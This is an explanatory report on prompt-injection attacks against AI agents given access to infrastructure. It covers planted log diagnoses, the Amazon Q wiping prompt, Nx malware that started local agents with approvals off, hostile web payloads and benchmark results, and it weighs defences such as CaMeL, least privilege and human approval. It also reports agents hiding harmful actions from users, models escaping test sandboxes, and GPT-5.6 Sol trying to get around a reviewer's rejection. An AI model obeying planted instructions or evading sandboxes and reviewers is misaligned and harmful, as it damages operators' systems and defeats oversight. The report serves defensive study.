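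The demonstration is weaker evidence that an agent would believe such a record. According to Arrucha, the agent's prompt described a login error beside a record of an unavailable monitor and told the agent to apply the remedy, and the planted record matched this description exactly. An outside attacker would have had to guess the description. Arrucha does not name the model or give the number of attempts. The article also describes how an attacker could then use the node's credentials to encrypt the company's cloud storage, but Straiker kept its attack inside one namespace.

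Arrucha blames the agent's configuration and writes that the same pattern exists in every organisation that gives autonomous agents access to infrastructure. One purpose-built target is too little evidence for a claim about every organisation, and the largest cloud companies sell agents with tighter defaults.

### What commercial agents may do by default

AWS's DevOps Agent, renamed AWS Ops Agent in December 2026, cannot access a customer's Kubernetes clusters until the customer sets up that access. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes the standard access as read-only and optionally limited to certain namespaces. In one of AWS's set-up guides, the customer selects the whole cluster, so in practice the agent may read a good deal.

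Takayama (2026) reports in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* that AWS first let the agent change a customer's resources on 25 August 2026. Changes are off by default, and to allow them, a customer must create a role for the agent and switch the feature on. A person must approve each change, and the agent receives temporary credentials for that operation only. It refuses to delete resources even with approval.

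AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows the ready-made role to take nearly every action in the account except those of services that manage identities and accounts. AWS treats the role as an upper limit and restricts the agent to a shorter list of operations. In Takayama's test, the agent could not restore a deleted firewall rule because that operation was not on the list, but it repaired a network route after Takayama approved the change.

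Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent also starts without access to a customer's resources. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that the customer assigns the agent groups of resources and chooses either a Reader or a Privileged level. Both levels include a role that lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription. A prompt injection might therefore cause even a Reader agent to silence a warning about the attack.

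A Reader agent that needs to change something can ask an administrator to lend it their permissions. In a deep investigation, the agent reuses the borrowed credential for every operation in that task, so an administrator who approves one reasonable request may also be authorising later ones.

Microsoft makes review the default approval setting for the agent as a whole, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in autonomous mode, so a customer who follows Microsoft's advice to review production incidents has to change the setting. Review covers only operations on Azure's infrastructure. Unless the customer adds separate controls, the agent can send an email or post a message without approval, and a misled agent could leak data that way.

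Both companies now let agents make changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work published up to August 2026 and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems.

### Why the audit log looks normal

Kubernetes can keep an audit log of requests to the API server. Each entry records the account, the action, the object, the time and whether the server allowed the request. When a misled agent applies a planted manifest, the entry is accurate but looks routine, because the request came from the agent's account, its role allowed it, and installing components is part of its job. The attacker never logged in to the cluster, so they don't appear in the log. As with any tool call, the injected text that caused the request stayed in the model's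 prompt, so the log doesn't contain it either.

In a case like Straiker's, the log would show an operations agent adding a monitoring component to production, but not the encryption, because programs running on a node can change files there without going through the API server.

The log may also show an agent's actions as an engineer's. An engineer can connect mcp-server-kubernetes to a cluster with their own configuration file, and the agent's requests then appear under the engineer's account. AWS announced a remedy for its own services in December 2026. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), the new service gives every agent a verifiable identity. This should help investigators tell an agent's actions from an employee's, but it won't show whether the agent was misled, because the agent's identity stays the same.

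Network records have a similar gap. The security company ARMO points out that AWS's flow logs record a connection but not the prompt or tool call that led to it.

AWS's agent also keeps a journal of its reasoning and actions, which AWS says the agent cannot alter. An investigator could match a change recorded in the audit log to the agent's reasoning just before it, and perhaps find the planted log entry. But a deceived agent will have recorded the false fault as real, so the investigator still has to find out who wrote the entry the agent relied on.

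SentinelOne suggests looking for unexpected commands that the tool server runs inside pods. This should work well for an agent that normally only reads logs, but poorly for one that routinely runs commands in pods. In the example above, the read-only agent would leave the clearest trace because the audit log would contain its rejected attempt to create a workload. The administrator agent's log would contain only successful requests.

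## Hostile prompts found on the web and in released software

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far, usually on systems they had built or copied, but real attackers also write prompts for AI agents. Apart from the attack on Cline, the two best-documented cases date from the summer of 2025, when outsiders put hostile prompts into software that developers then installed in the normal way. Security companies have since searched the web for similar text.

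### A deletion order in Amazon's coding assistant

The Visual Studio Code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant, had nearly a million installations. On 13 July 2025, an outsider added malicious code to the extension's repository, and Amazon published the code four days later in version 1.84.0, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*.

The code contained a prompt that instructed an AI agent to return the computer to "a near-factory state", as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists the intended targets: the user's files, storage buckets and servers in Amazon's cloud, and the accounts that give people and programs access to that cloud. If a developer had broad permissions, the deletions could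 have reached a live service.

The official extension would have supplied this prompt, so the model could have refused it only because of what it requested.

The attacker got the prompt into the release through Amazon's build service, CodeBuild, without having to deceive a model. CodeBuild automatically ran code from outsiders' pull requests. AWS (2025) explains that the attacker used such a build to extract CodeBuild's GitHub access token from the build's memory. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that this token had inappropriate permissions. The attacker could therefore write to the repository, and the next release automatically included the change.

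Nobody reported any damage. AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from executing, and a spokesperson told SC Media that the attack had affected no customer resources. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, however, says the payload did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo.

In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, Corey Quinn, an expert on Amazon's cloud, doubted that Amazon could be so sure, because the prompt told the agent to log its deletions in a file on the machine it was wiping, where Amazon could not see it. The criticism is fair, but every copy of version 1.84.0 contained the same mistake, so the deletions probably failed everywhere.

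The Stack thinks the mistake was probably deliberate, and the attacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". Michael Bargury, who later investigated the Cline incident, told The Stack that the same access would have let the attacker put a backdoor on every machine that used these tools. No agent is known to have acted on the prompt, so it is unclear from this incident whether Amazon Q would have followed it.

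Amazon replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. It also made it harder for code in CodeBuild to read a build's memory. It still advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, because a stranger's code can access anything the build can.

Wiz's researchers then examined CodeBuild and found that, in some of Amazon's repositories, outsiders could bypass the filters that controlled whose pull requests started a build. AWS (2026) reports fixing those filters within 48 hours and adding protection for builds that hold credentials in memory. Amazon also audited all its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

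### Malware that prompted its victims' own agents

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with several million downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm. These versions remained there for about four hours.

The attack began with a title, as in the Cline incident, but no model read this title. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that an automated job inserted the titles of pull requests into a shell command without checking them. The attacker submitted a title containing shell commands, and the job ran them, which gave the attacker a GitHub token that could change the repository. The attacker used this token to start the publishing job with an altered script, which stole the npm token.

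The malicious versions ran a script during installation. Ordinary code in the script collected the victim's GitHub token, npm settings and environment variables. The script then looked for three command-line agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and started them with options that turn off approval requests. It prompted them to list files that might be of interest, such as settings files or cryptocurrency wallets.

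*Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that one version of the prompt told the agent to list files without opening them. The malware's own code then read the files and uploaded their contents to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. A model that refuses to steal secrets might still agree to list some file names.

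This was a hostile prompt but not prompt injection in the usual sense, because no agent treated data as an instruction. The malware could already run commands on the machine, and it prompted the agent as the machine's owner would. It could have searched for files with ordinary code, but Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that a prompt is more flexible and may get past security software not designed to detect it.

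In practice, the agents added little. Wiz collected the leaked data of more than a thousand victims and found several points at which the plan failed:

- About half the victims had none of the three agents installed.
- Some agents lacked working credentials or had run out of paid credit, and some copies of Claude required the user to approve the option that switches off approvals.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests.
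- Gemini's default limits on which folders it can search blocked almost a quarter of its attempts.
- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The agents' part of the theft succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found more than 2,000 valid secrets in the whole leak but fewer than 100 in the 20,000 files taken this way, so ordinary code had taken nearly all of the secrets.

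The attackers also changed the prompt during the attack. One version described the agent as an authorised penetration tester, a person hired to look for security flaws. Wiz found that this phrase led to refusals. A later version called it a simple "file-search agent" and did not mention security. Pasquini and Shah saw a similar difference in their tests on logs.

The theft exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, and in a second phase somebody used stolen tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the attack on one unnamed company. An employee's editor updated an Nx plug-in, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. An intruder whom Google tracks as UNC6426 then gained access to the company's build pipeline. The pipeline's role in Amazon's cloud had permission to create new roles, so the intruder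 created an administrator role.

This took less than 72 hours. The intruder copied stored files and destroyed production servers and databases, much the same harm that the Amazon Q prompt had called for. The malware prompted an agent on the employee's computer, and Google Cloud describes the case as an attack that used a language model to help harvest credentials. But the intruder apparently didn't need a model's help to reach the servers, because the malware obtained GitHub tokens with an ordinary command, according to Gooding and colleagues.

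Nx no longer uses long-lived npm tokens. A person must now confirm each release with two-factor authentication and approve every automated job that an outsider's contribution would start.

### Searching billions of web pages

Anyone can put a hostile prompt on a web page for an agent to read. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each described such prompts that they had found on the web.

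Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month, mostly from the English-speaking web. It first searched for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were articles about prompt injection that quoted these phrases as examples. Google then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each passage and whether it belonged to the surrounding text, and people checked the results.

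Google sorted the remaining prompts by their apparent purpose. Some were jokes, such as instructions for agents to change their tone. Others were meant to add useful context to AI summaries, get a business recommended above its competitors, or keep agents away, as on one site that directed them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed a smaller number as malicious because they were meant to steal data or delete files. Most of these still looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work.

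The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive, which varies from month to month. The increase is still reasonable evidence that more people are trying the technique.

Forcepoint's researchers monitored live websites for four phrases, including "If you are an LLM". In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani examined ten of the results, checking whether the text was hidden and whether it addressed an AI directly or only quoted an example. Sewani then labelled each payload by its apparent purpose.

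| What the text asked an agent to do | Where it was | Sewani's label |
|---|---|---|
| Send a secret key | Code comment | Theft of a key |
| Refuse questions about the page and write a poem about corn | Hidden text | Denial of service |
| Open the site's administration page | Code comment | Unauthorised navigation |
| Send users to the site | Nearly invisible text | Traffic hijacking |
| Credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows" | Hidden footer | Output hijacking |
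| Delete a folder and everything in it | Visible text | Data destruction |
| Pay $5,000 through PayPal | Code comment | Financial fraud |
| Change its answer | Hidden text | Output hijacking |
| Give a generic refusal | Code comment | Denial of service |
| Send a donation through a payment link | Page metadata | Financial fraud |

Sewani assumes hostile intent more readily than Google does. Google would probably have called the poem about corn a prank. Whoever wrote the text that requested a refusal labelled it "AI funnies". Sewani interprets that label as a disguise, but it may be accurate. The text that requested a secret key also told the agent not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so that page may have been part of a game.

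The deletion order is more worrying because an agent with a shell could carry it out. The command would use administrator rights to delete a folder and its contents. It named a specific folder, perhaps a backup, so on most computers it would presumably have deleted nothing.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a severity scale to separate pranks from attacks in an earlier survey, *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). The scale rates playful or protective text as low, attempts to bias an AI's judgement as medium, fraud as high, and destruction of data as critical. These ratings reflect the harm a payload would do if it worked, because the researchers had little information about which payloads did. They found a page advertising supposed military glasses that contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. They knew of no confirmed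 case of such an attack succeeding against a reviewer in use.

### What a search for known phrases can find

All the payloads in the Google and Forcepoint surveys came from searches for familiar wording. Such searches would probably have missed Friendly Fire's README and the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither survey team had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025, which suggests that attackers had not yet adopted them on a large scale. These findings are hard to interpret because Google acknowledges that its filter could miss unusual wording, which a skilled attacker has good reason to use.

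Both surveys also covered only public pages. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, including most large social networks, and a company's logs and support tickets are not on the public web. An outsider could send false repair instructions to a thousand companies' servers without the text appearing on any page that Google searched.

Sewani suspects organised tooling because the same template appears on several sites. The template could also have spread as a joke that website owners copied from one another, and the shared wording alone is not enough to tell which happened.

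None of these surveys could observe whether an agent had read a planted prompt and obeyed it, so they also don't show that any attack succeeded. Prompt injection is hard to find in records of actual break-ins. Google Cloud's breakdown of how intruders entered cloud systems in the second half of 2025 lists phishing, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, insiders, misconfiguration and software flaws, but not prompt injection. Few companies had given agents control of their systems by then, and some cases may have been missed because an investigator could easily record a misled agent's action as legitimate.

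### Campaigns and criminal tools since July 2026

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two operations that looked more organised. The first used a website that claimed to offer a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The site's owner had filled the page with search terms so that a developer or an agent looking for help with Python would find it. Human visitors saw a request to pay for a key to use the library. Hidden text gave agents step-by-step instructions and code for paying the fee in cryptocurrency.

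The fee was 0.0012 ether, or a few dollars. Amit Banker of Zscaler said in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attacker may have chosen a small sum to stay within agents' spending limits. Such a payment looks like an ordinary business expense, so an agent has less reason to flag it than a demand for $5,000.

Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a browser and a payment tool, running it with each of 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, another Llama model, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also copied planted commands most often in Shah's tests. In the second operation, the attacker wanted agents to accept a fraudulent website as legitimate, and two of the 26 models misjudged the site.

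The researchers traced the first operation to a GitHub account with ten repositories connected to similar websites, which asked agents for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market reports. This is better evidence of a campaign than anything in the April surveys. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount on the page, so there is still no evidence of victims.

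There is also weak evidence that criminals are becoming more interested in prompt injection specifically. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67%. However, this figure combines three topics, two of which have plenty of harmless uses, and discussion of AI in general rose by 45% on the same forums.

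The tools for sale on these forums mostly use agents to attack other systems. One seller advertised MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking agent that runs on stolen keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines.

Other criminals use interest in agents to lure victims. Forum members discussed FakeGit, a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as add-ons for agents, including MCP servers. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET has also seen a big rise in malicious toolsets. A developer who installs one of the FakeGit add-ons may be running ordinary malware, which works without manipulating a model.

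## Limiting what a misled agent can do

A company that connects an agent to its servers can rely on the model's training to make it refuse outsiders' instructions, or it can assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what the agent can do. Most companies do some of both. They have to decide how far to trust the training before they decide which credentials to give the agent, because prompt injection is a reason to withhold an administrator's credential only if the model might obey planted text.

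### What training has achieved

OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to write attacks, and trains its other models to resist them while still finishing the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own test, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that worked fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480.

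OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing, so attacks from outside the company are more informative. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, has collected attacks that people wrote for its public competitions. Developers run these attacks on their models and estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. The table gives the results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 and other models, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

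| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt. If every attempt in every scenario had that chance of succeeding, the rate for 15 attempts would have been about 3%. The measured rate for 15 attempts was lower, which suggests that the successes came mostly from a few weak scenarios.

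OpenAI ran 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks from 2026 and reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That fall of more than two thirds is a large improvement. Sol's rate in Anthropic's comparison was 20.0%, so the two companies evidently ran different tests, and nobody can rank Astra against Opus 5 from these figures.

Anthropic has reported further progress since Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to that point on the Gray Swan test. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Cheaper models are still weaker. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5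 has improved a great deal but resists fewer attacks than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

Progress has not been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections than before, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

A model's resistance also depends heavily on where it is used. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards outside the model lowered that chance only to 57.1%. Opus 5 did much better in a web browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have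 solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The benchmark's main result looks too optimistic next to Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, which got Opus 5 to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Rehberger wrote his attack specifically for Claude Code, while the benchmark reuses attacks written for other models. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than fixed attacks do.

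### A public competition

Gray Swan also tested models against human attackers, in a three-week competition that it ran with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

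In each of the 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled part of one email, file, web page or similar source. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message. The attacker must get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer showed no sign of it, because users often read only that answer.

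Every model failed on some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a rate per attempt can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

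The success rates are also lower because an attack counted only if the agent hid the harmful action. If an agent had deleted a database and then admitted it, the attack would have counted as a failure. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those.

The competition was also easier than a real attack because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They turned off extended reasoning in most models, although reasoning seemed to make one model, Kimi K2, more resistant. All the models date from 2025.

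The most successful technique was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a speaker largely by style. In another template, attackers told the model that it was inside a simulation and offered it a fake control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The benchmark's 44 successful attacks on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, with success rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model.

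More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's resistance to prompt injection and its score on a difficult science test, and the link could have been due to chance. A developer's training methods seemed to matter more. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, concluded that training has to be combined with designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from directing its actions.

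Training has made successful prompt injections much rarer, which is a large improvement for an agent that can only draft emails. But it is not enough to protect an agent that can delete a production database, because a patient attacker can make thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed.

### Permissions and credentials

Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. It doesn't rely on the model's judgement, because the system that receives the agent's requests refuses any that those permissions don't cover. Suppose a shop wants an agent to restart its checkout service when it fails. The shop gives the agent permission to read that service's logs and restart it, but not to read the payroll team's secrets or create roles. If an injection leads the agent to try either of those, it will get an error message.

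Most of the work in limiting an agent's permissions is determining what its task needs. An agent with too few permissions will fail during an unusual incident, and the easiest fix is to give it more. The available permissions can also be broader than the task. Kubernetes, for example, has no separate permission for restarting a deployment. The usual restart command edits the deployment's description, and an account that can edit the description can also replace the program that the deployment runs.

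Chu recommends withdrawing or narrowing permissions when the task ends. A short-lived credential does this automatically by expiring after minutes or hours. This mainly protects against theft. The npm token used against Cline still worked eight days after the company began replacing its credentials; a one-hour token would have expired by then. Short lifetimes do little against a misled agent, which can do its damage while the credential is valid. They also require a service that issues new credentials, and a long job may stop halfway if it cannot get one.

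### Sandboxes and network limits

In Friendly Fire, the attacker's program ran directly on the developer's machine. If it had run in a sandbox that held only a copy of the library under review, it could have damaged little except that copy.

Limiting network access adds protection against theft. If the sandbox can connect only to addresses on an approved list, a program that finds a secret cannot send it to the attacker's server or download more malware from it. But coding agents need to download packages, so the list usually has to include some public sites, and an attacker may be able to use one of them. In the GitInject tests, the agent posted a stolen token in a comment on GitHub, a site it had to reach to do its job. A strict list also interrupts legitimate work whenever a project needs a new address.

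A sandbox helps much less with an operations agent, because the agent's purpose is to change something outside the sandbox. A cluster credential works just as well from inside, and the API server will carry out a harmful request if the credential allows it.

Companies also need a sandbox that is secure even if the model tries to escape it. Anthropic tested whether its models would stay inside a deliberately weakened sandbox in more than 1,800 scenarios, with no attacker involved. Most of the tasks could be completed only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected a test, which makes its behaviour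 in real use harder to predict. Keeping credentials where the agent cannot find them is safer than relying on it to stay in the sandbox.

### A fixed menu of actions

A company can go further and stop the agent from writing commands. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built an agent that responds to security alerts by choosing from six actions: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script the company has prepared.

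The model only chooses an action from a menu and supplies a value, such as the address to block. Ordinary software checks that the action is on the menu and that the value has the right form, then inserts the value into a prepared command. It also scans the finished command for programs not on an approved list and for characters with special meaning to a shell. Even an attacker with full control of the model cannot make it write its own command.

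The attacker can still influence which action the agent chooses. A planted log entry might persuade the agent to block the shop's own payment provider, whose address is valid. Koutidis and colleagues limit how many actions the system takes at once and how soon it can repeat one against the same target, which reduces the damage but doesn't prevent the mistake. A useful menu of actions may also include dangerous ones, and this one includes deleting files. The main drawback is that the agent can't carry out a repair that nobody added to the menu in advance.

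The system also uses a language model to screen incoming text. In a test with 200 attacks, this raised the share detected from 25.0% to 94.5%, but the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on the researchers' computer. The attacks came from public collections of harmful requests, which a security log would rarely contain. The test is therefore weak evidence that screening would catch a plausible false diagnosis, the kind of attack that log filters have mostly missed. The menu still limits what the agent can do when screening fails.

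A small program could hold the Kubernetes credential and give the checkout agent a single tool that restarts one of the shop's named services. The agent could not then replace the software that a service runs, even though the credential would allow it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Restricting tools one at a time can miss dangers that arise from combining them. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, described a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an outsider can plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to find the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft.

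The trifecta is easy to check but covers only data theft. An agent following a planted runbook could delete the checkout deployment without reading anything private or sending anything out.

Meta's Rule of Two, published later in 2025, covers such cases too. Until models can reliably detect injections, it advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
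- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

The checkout agent has all three, since it reads logs that visitors can write to, has access to production and restarts services. The shop could let the agent only recommend restarts, not perform them. It could also reduce the agent's exposure to visitors' text with a tool like AIOpsShield, which removes their words from the logs. Without access to production, though, the agent would have nothing to repair.

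The rule depends on classifying the agent correctly. Cline's issue job read strangers' text and could run commands, but it appeared to have little access to anything sensitive. Its developers would have had to know that it shared a build cache with the job that held the publishing credentials to see that it could affect that job. Even a correctly classified agent with only two of the properties is not guaranteed to be safe.

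### Restarting a service with CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, is meant to let an agent read hostile text and still act. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL's main parts as a privileged model that sees only trusted instructions, a quarantined model that handles untrusted data, and an interpreter that runs the plan and enforces rules as it does so.

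Suppose an engineer types, "Find out which checkout service is failing and restart it." The privileged model, here called the planner, receives this request and a list of tools. It does not see any logs. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
logs = read_logs("checkout")
service = ask_reader(logs, "Which service is failing?")
restart(service)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the logs. An outsider has planted a sentence in them that recommends deleting the payment database. The interpreter records that the variable `logs` contains text from outsiders, and the planner never reads that text.

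On the second line, the interpreter passes the logs to the quarantined model, here called the reader. The reader has no tools and can only return an answer, so it cannot delete anything even if the planted sentence misleads it. The program also contains no deletion step, and nothing in the logs can add one.

But the attacker can still affect the answer. If the attacker wrote a better payload, claiming that the payment database is the failing service, the reader might return that database's name. The interpreter has recorded that the name depends on text from outsiders. Before it runs the third line, it checks the company's policy for the restart tool. The policy might allow a name taken from the logs only if it is on a list of checkout services, and otherwise require a person's approval. The payment database is not on the list, so the restart does not go ahead without approval.

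If the attacker instead gets the reader to name a healthy checkout service, the policy allows the restart. The shop might lose a few seconds of orders, and the real fault would remain. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" claims provable security for CaMeL, but the proof can cover only what the interpreter enforces, not whether the log entries are true or the policy is sound.

CaMeL attaches information about authority to each value, so the software no longer has to rely on the model to track whose text it is acting on. This resembles Norm Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem, in which the compiler held a separate key for each file.

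Such tracking can prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. The strictest defence that Choi and colleagues tested, which works similarly, cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by more than half. A company would also have to write policies for every tool and keep them up to date.

### When nobody can write the plan in advance

The planner can write every step of the restart before anyone reads a log, but many incidents cannot be fully planned in advance. When an engineer asks an agent to find out why the checkout is slow, the cause could be in the database, the network or yesterday's release. Each result determines the next step, and that result may contain an attacker's text. If the planner reads it to revise the plan, the attacker can influence what the planner writes.

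Separating investigation from repair can partly limit the damage. The agent can investigate freely with read-only tools and no way to send data out, then choose from a short list of repairs, such as restarting a service or returning to the previous version. This would handle many routine incidents, and an engineer would handle faults that need a repair not on the list.

*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a looser separation. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to another, which can act but never reads the material. Keeping the hints short leaves less room for an attacker's instructions. In tests on coding and other tasks, this design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks. But it has no formal guarantee, and even a very short hint could contain an instruction such as "restart the payment database".

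*Conflux* (2026) takes a stricter approach. It defines DC(*e*, *a*) as the set of people or programs whose information influenced action *a* during run *e*. The software allows the action only if this set is known and not empty, and every member has permission to take the action themselves. A stranger has no permission to restart the shop's services, so the software blocks a restart influenced by a stranger's log entry.

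This rule needs no advance plan, and it stops outsiders from using the agent's authority. In an online shop, though, it could block most useful repairs, because nearly every log contains something a visitor wrote. *Conflux* acknowledges that the rule can refuse legitimate tasks and makes no claim about how much useful work remains possible.

The objection is therefore right about fully open-ended work. If an agent can read anything and decide freely what to do about it, no current design can guarantee that an outsider has not influenced its decision. But a design can limit how much the model has to decide. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that with good design, a model has to resist injection only in narrow tasks with structured input. It is easier to test whether a model can pick the failing service from a list of four than whether it can handle any incident safely.

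### Asking a person first

Nearly all these designs send the hard cases to a person for approval. That person can stop any attack, including one nobody foresaw, if they understand the request and are willing to refuse it. Waiting for approval slows the agent, which matters when a shop is losing orders.

People who are asked to approve too many commands stop reading them. If an engineer approves 200 harmless commands each working day and meets one attack a month, only about one command in 4,000 is bad, and all the others have taught the engineer to say yes. Chu recommends asking only about actions with serious effects that are hard to reverse, which would leave few enough requests for the engineer to examine.

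Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action if the explanation they see is false. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the approval screen repeated the attacker's forged information. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' study succeeded thousands of times in making an agent cause harm and then give an innocent-sounding account of its work. The agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested added correct details about the company's system to a false diagnosis, which would have made the diagnosis more convincing.

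The approval screen should therefore get its facts from ordinary software and not from the model. For the checkout agent, it could show the exact command, the service it would affect and a note that the service's name came from a log that visitors can write to. An engineer who reads that note might well pause before approving the command. A paragraph by the agent about the urgent need for a restart would give them much less information for judging whether the command is safe.

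Another model can review requests faster than a person, but *Architecting Secure AI Agents* warns that an injection may mislead the reviewer as well. The agent also has to accept the reviewer's decision. After Codex's automatic reviewer rejected an action in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it.

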